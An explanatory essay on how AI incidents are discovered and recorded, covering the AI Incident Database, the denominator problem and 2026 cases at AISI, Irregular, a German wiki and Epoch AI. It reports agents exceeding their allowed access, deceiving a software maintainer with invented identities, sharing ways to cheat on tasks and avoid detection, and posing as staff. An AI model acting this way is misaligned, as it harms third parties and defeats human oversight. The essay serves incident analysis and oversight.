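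Human editors avoid many such errors but can handle fewer cases, and they depend on what journalists choose to cover. News reports favour surprising or controversial events, and nearly all those in the AI Incident Database are in English. News reports also leave out most of what an investigator would want. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public data excludes an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which are useful for finding causes but may be too sensitive to publish.

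### What the AI Incident Database can teach

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, argue that the database has not achieved its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but that it does show how companies, victims, governments and the public behave after an AI system causes harm.

The researchers downloaded the whole database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. They sorted every incident by who had developed the system, who had used it and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response. Finally, they grouped similar incidents, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, and compared those that had drawn a response with those that had not.

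Editors started tagging responses in 2023, hoping companies would explain what had gone wrong and what they would change. Only five of the 163 reports they had tagged were official, proactive responses from a developer or an organisation using the system. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, or a comment that a journalist had obtained from the company. Some of the company comments shifted the blame. For example, when a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said that customers could adapt it to their own practice.

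Even the official responses had little technical value. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post about learning from the episode but, as in the other official responses, did not explain what it had learned or would do differently. Richards and colleagues treat Macrae's detailed analysis of the Tempe crash as an exception, which the public investigators' reports made possible.

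Later researchers can learn much more from news reports about a community's reaction to an incident than about the technology involved. In 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated fake nude images of girls. The police recovered no images, and the news coverage could not show which software the students had used or how it worked. It did show parents organising, the school promising to teach students about misuse, and a 14-year-old victim lobbying in Washington with her mother. The state then committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images.

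Richards and colleagues also claim that having a known culprit does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and used the system made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of those with responses. This is weak evidence, because most of the tagged responses came from people other than the culprit. The sample is also small: about 16 of the 48 incidents with responses were in this group, compared with about 22 if responses were spread evenly, and the difference could be chance.

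Their suggestion that organisations get better responses than individual users is similarly tentative. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened an inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. The gaps they found in the record may be more useful. They found only one response to the incidents in which a government's use of AI harmed the public, although some people were wrongly arrested. A gap can mean that nobody responded or that no editor found the response, so gaps are best used to pick cases for closer study.

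### The missing denominator

Neither database can show how often AI fails. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms means little unless we also know how many opportunities for harm there were.

Suppose hospitals use an AI tool to decide which patients to see first, and a database lists 20 harmful errors in the first year and 40 in the second. The table gives three explanations for the increase.

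| What happened between the two years | Errors per 10,000 patients, first year | Second year | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool assessed 100,000 patients each year, and the press reported every error | 2 | 4 | The tool became more dangerous |
| Its use grew from 100,000 patients to 400,000, and the press reported every error | 2 | 1 | The tool became safer |
| The tool assessed 100,000 patients each year, but the press missed half the errors in the first | 4 | 4 | Nothing changed except the reporting |

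Regulators can calculate a crash rate for driverless cars by dividing crashes by miles driven. In recruitment, employers do not have to disclose when they use AI to screen applicants, so nobody knows how many decisions it influences. In health care, people could reasonably disagree about whether to count patients or outputs. If a tool produces 100 outputs for each patient, 40 errors among 100,000 patients can be reported as four per 10,000 patients or four per million outputs, and a developer would probably prefer to publish the second figure.

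Testers know how many times they ran a test, which gives them an advantage over databases, but their figures are still easy to misuse. In July 2026 agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs in its first search, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the two can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and repeated a single difficult exercise, while Anthropic searched a large collection of different tests.

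### Testers who found their own mistakes

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122, using software and expert readers. They found that the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

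In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on an alert person.

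Because AISI ran the test, it could connect what the agents did online with the instructions they had received. Some instructions contained an error that made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. The error was only part of the explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI could also compare the models. The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent and the true difference could be smaller or larger.

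AISI was also investigating itself. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had lacked monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Nobody outside AISI had checked these findings. AISI said METR would carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

EDRM (2026) reports that Irregular, the company behind Anthropic's faulty test environments, also ran the environments in incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI, and that it attributed Meta's incident to the fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Each developer could study only its own models' behaviour, but Irregular could notice that the same exercise, with a fictional company whose name matched a real website, had misled models from several developers.

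According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, nobody noticed sooner because logs from a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything, and because the models usually went astray only after hundreds of steps. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but does not give the number of attacks. It does not name its customers, and it waited to publish until they had made their own statements. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), which relays interviews by the news site The Record, reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several compromises sound like one.

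Irregular counted underlying faults, whereas Anthropic counted the organisations its models had broken into. Both counts are legitimate, but a reader who wants to know how many organisations agents attacked needs Anthropic's. Irregular thought the incident revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. Anthropic, however, concluded in September that its models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly.

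### The German wiki and the people who went looking

The moderator of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, first noticed what looked like spam on 2 June. Within two weeks there were thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand, every evening for six weeks. The moderator could see every message but had little reason to suspect that a leading AI company's agents were writing them.

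Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd worked this out in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) sets out the evidence. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, using the wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. About half had chosen names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had later visited the site repeatedly.

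All this evidence was circumstantial, since the researchers had no transcripts and could not tell what tasks OpenAI had set. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, information that no search of public websites could have provided. Four people also said that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted a broader inquiry but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It confirmed the wiki incident only after the article appeared, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

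Other volunteers then joined in. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding one new site after another. Reuters reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and thought there were almost certainly more.

Old public logs from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security problems, were another source. Agents had asked the service to open websites they could not reach directly. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used the logs to trace agents back to at least 6 March, two months earlier than previously known. They found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents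 Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, also reported failed attempts to hack an education database in the United States and Canada's national archives. They found no case in which agents had obtained information that was not already public.

Such records show which pages someone requested and when, but rarely who was responsible. Cable and colleagues could link only some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. In the separate breach of an Australian health-statistics portal, OpenAI knew that the agent was its own, but the government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

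### Two accounts of one event

The clearest comparison between a tester and its target comes from a test by Trajectory Labs, a research company, of whether AI agents would break rules when faced with an impossible task. The company told the agents to get the official answers to non-existent problems from a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website.

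Epoch noticed the traffic and gave the agents a way to message its staff, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian report. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory found the same activity by reading transcripts and contacted Epoch the next morning. The two agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

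Each organisation then published its own account. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents accessed no private data, which only Epoch was well placed to check. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not verify. Trajectory could also explain the instructions that had pushed the agents so hard, and it admitted failings in its own procedures. Because Epoch published its account, readers did not have to rely on the tester's word about the damage its test had done, and Epoch learned from Trajectory's why it had been attacked.

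| Incident | Who found it | What they could see | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | AISI's security staff | Network traffic, instructions and all 122 runs | When the agents understood that their targets were real |
| Tests run by Irregular | Developers, with Irregular | Developers saw their own models' transcripts; Irregular saw a fault several customers shared | Developers could not see each other's cases |
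| German wiki, May to June | A moderator saw spam; outside researchers recognised agents; Reuters spoke to insiders | Public messages, server logs and what insiders said | The agents' tasks, private reasoning and training |
| Probes of public data sites, from March or earlier | Cable and colleagues | Records of pages requested | Who ran all the agents |
| Australian health-statistics portal, June | OpenAI, in August | Its own agents' activity | The full effect on the portal, without the government's help |
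| Epoch's website, October | Epoch and Trajectory, separately | Epoch saw the requests and messages; Trajectory saw the transcripts | Epoch could not verify the model; Trajectory could not check Epoch's data |

### Why their lessons differ

These groups reach different findings largely because they see different evidence. A website owner can see an agent's requests and learn how to block them, while the agent's developer can read its reasoning and examine its training to investigate why it tried to get in. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the summer's disclosures as four instances of the same escape, because they involved separate failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and test design. Someone with access to only one of these cases would probably mistake its fault for the general problem.

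Ideas of harm also differ. AISI found no real-world harm, although its agents had tried to deceive a software maintainer. The hijacking of the wiki gave its moderator tens of hours of unpaid work, and the OECD's monitor classed it as actual harm to property and a community. OpenAI did not disclose the hijacking for weeks, and the harm was far below the threshold that California's law generally sets.

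None of these groups could compel anyone to hand over evidence. AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models and models with weaker safeguards, and journalists depend on sources who are willing to talk. A prosecutor or regulator can demand records, and a parliamentary committee can question executives in public, but they usually start after someone else has found something to investigate.

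The investigators with the best access also tended to have the most to lose by publishing what they found. Irregular sells its services to the companies whose models it tests, and it withheld their names from its report and followed their timetable. METR also depended on a developer's goodwill when it wrote about Hugging Face. Von Arx and Byrd did not depend on OpenAI, so they were free to publish all their findings, but they had access only to what agents had left in public. AISI is a partial exception because it relied on both developers' cooperation and still named their models.

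This is a strong argument for having several kinds of finder. OpenAI had limited METR's inquiry to events from 26 June, but Cable and colleagues date the wiki activity to between 24 May and 22 June. Readers who relied on METR's report or OpenAI's own would not have known about it.

An investigator with powers like the NTSB's would reduce the need for volunteers to guess at what happened from rival statements, but it would still miss things that people tell only to reporters. After the crash in Tempe, journalists reported on problems inside Uber that the board had not explored.

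### The costs of dividing the work

Dividing the work among organisations can make one incident look like several. The fault in Irregular's exercise produced statements from several developers and from Irregular itself, and a reader could easily take them for reports of unrelated events. There was a similar error in the OECD's monitor, which listed the wiki three times. Developers, testers and victims also spend time reconstructing the same attack, although the October case shows that some duplication is worthwhile because the second account can confirm or correct the first.

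Definitions are harder to reconcile. McGregor describes a long-standing difference between security specialists, who are used to sharing information about weaknesses, and product safety specialists, who deal with harm and therefore with lawsuits. He had expected companies and governments to contribute to a network of linked databases, but eight years later it has not developed as he hoped. Many companies log complaints and bug reports but do not call them incidents because they are wary of lawsuits.

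He therefore advises governments to begin with security incidents, where agreement is easier. That would cover the attack on Epoch's website, but not a wrongful arrest based on faulty facial recognition or a hospital tool that gives a sick patient too low a priority. Starting with security is politically sensible, as long as governments do not treat the resulting count as a measure of all the harm AI causes.

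The most serious problem is that nobody has the job of putting the findings together. By early June, a moderator in Germany was deleting strange messages, urlquery.net held months of unusual requests, and some of OpenAI's staff had noticed a message board inside the company. There was no obvious place to report any of this. A body that received all three reports might have recognised a pattern before the attack on Hugging Face in July, though it might also have missed the pattern, since the moderator had no reason to report spam to an AI investigator.

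Lessons get lost for the same reason. In August OpenAI and METR described how agents had used an internal package store as a message board. Two months later Trajectory's agents did much the same with a shared package store. Trajectory may have read the reports and accepted the risk, or overlooked the resemblance. Either way, nobody was responsible for warning small testers that their set-up had the same weakness, or for checking that they had dealt with it.

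As a first step, a UN scientific panel published a brief on the OpenAI incident in September (described in *Who Can Say No?* by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). But a summary of published accounts cannot fill the gaps in those accounts. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common format for near misses, covering what the agent was asked to do, which limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. Adding a shared reference number, as security specialists already do for software flaws, would let Irregular, Anthropic and Meta publish separately while still showing which events had the same cause.

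Someone would have to assign the numbers, compare the accounts and ask about contradictions. A public body would be the natural choice, but it should not replace the others who find incidents, because a government can dismiss its members, as happened at the Cyber Safety Review Board. The volunteers who found the wiki could continue without anyone's permission.

Even a well-run central record would miss failures that nobody is looking for. Volunteers found OpenAI's agents partly because there were thousands of these agents and they wrote on public websites. Suppose a small accountancy firm runs an agent on a freely downloaded model, and the agent deletes a client's invoices. The model's developer cannot see this, no journalist is likely to hear of it, and the firm may simply restore a backup. Matias and Zhang note that people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI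 agents by early 2026. Half of the downloads were for agents designed to run outside a confined environment, and most of those agents could, for example, browse the web or control a computer.

Matias and Zhang recommend making it easier to report. For the accountancy firm, that would mean a short form, no requirement to prove what caused the failure, and a reply saying whether others had seen the same thing. The firm would probably not know whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or its own settings, so the body receiving the form would need staff who could find out.
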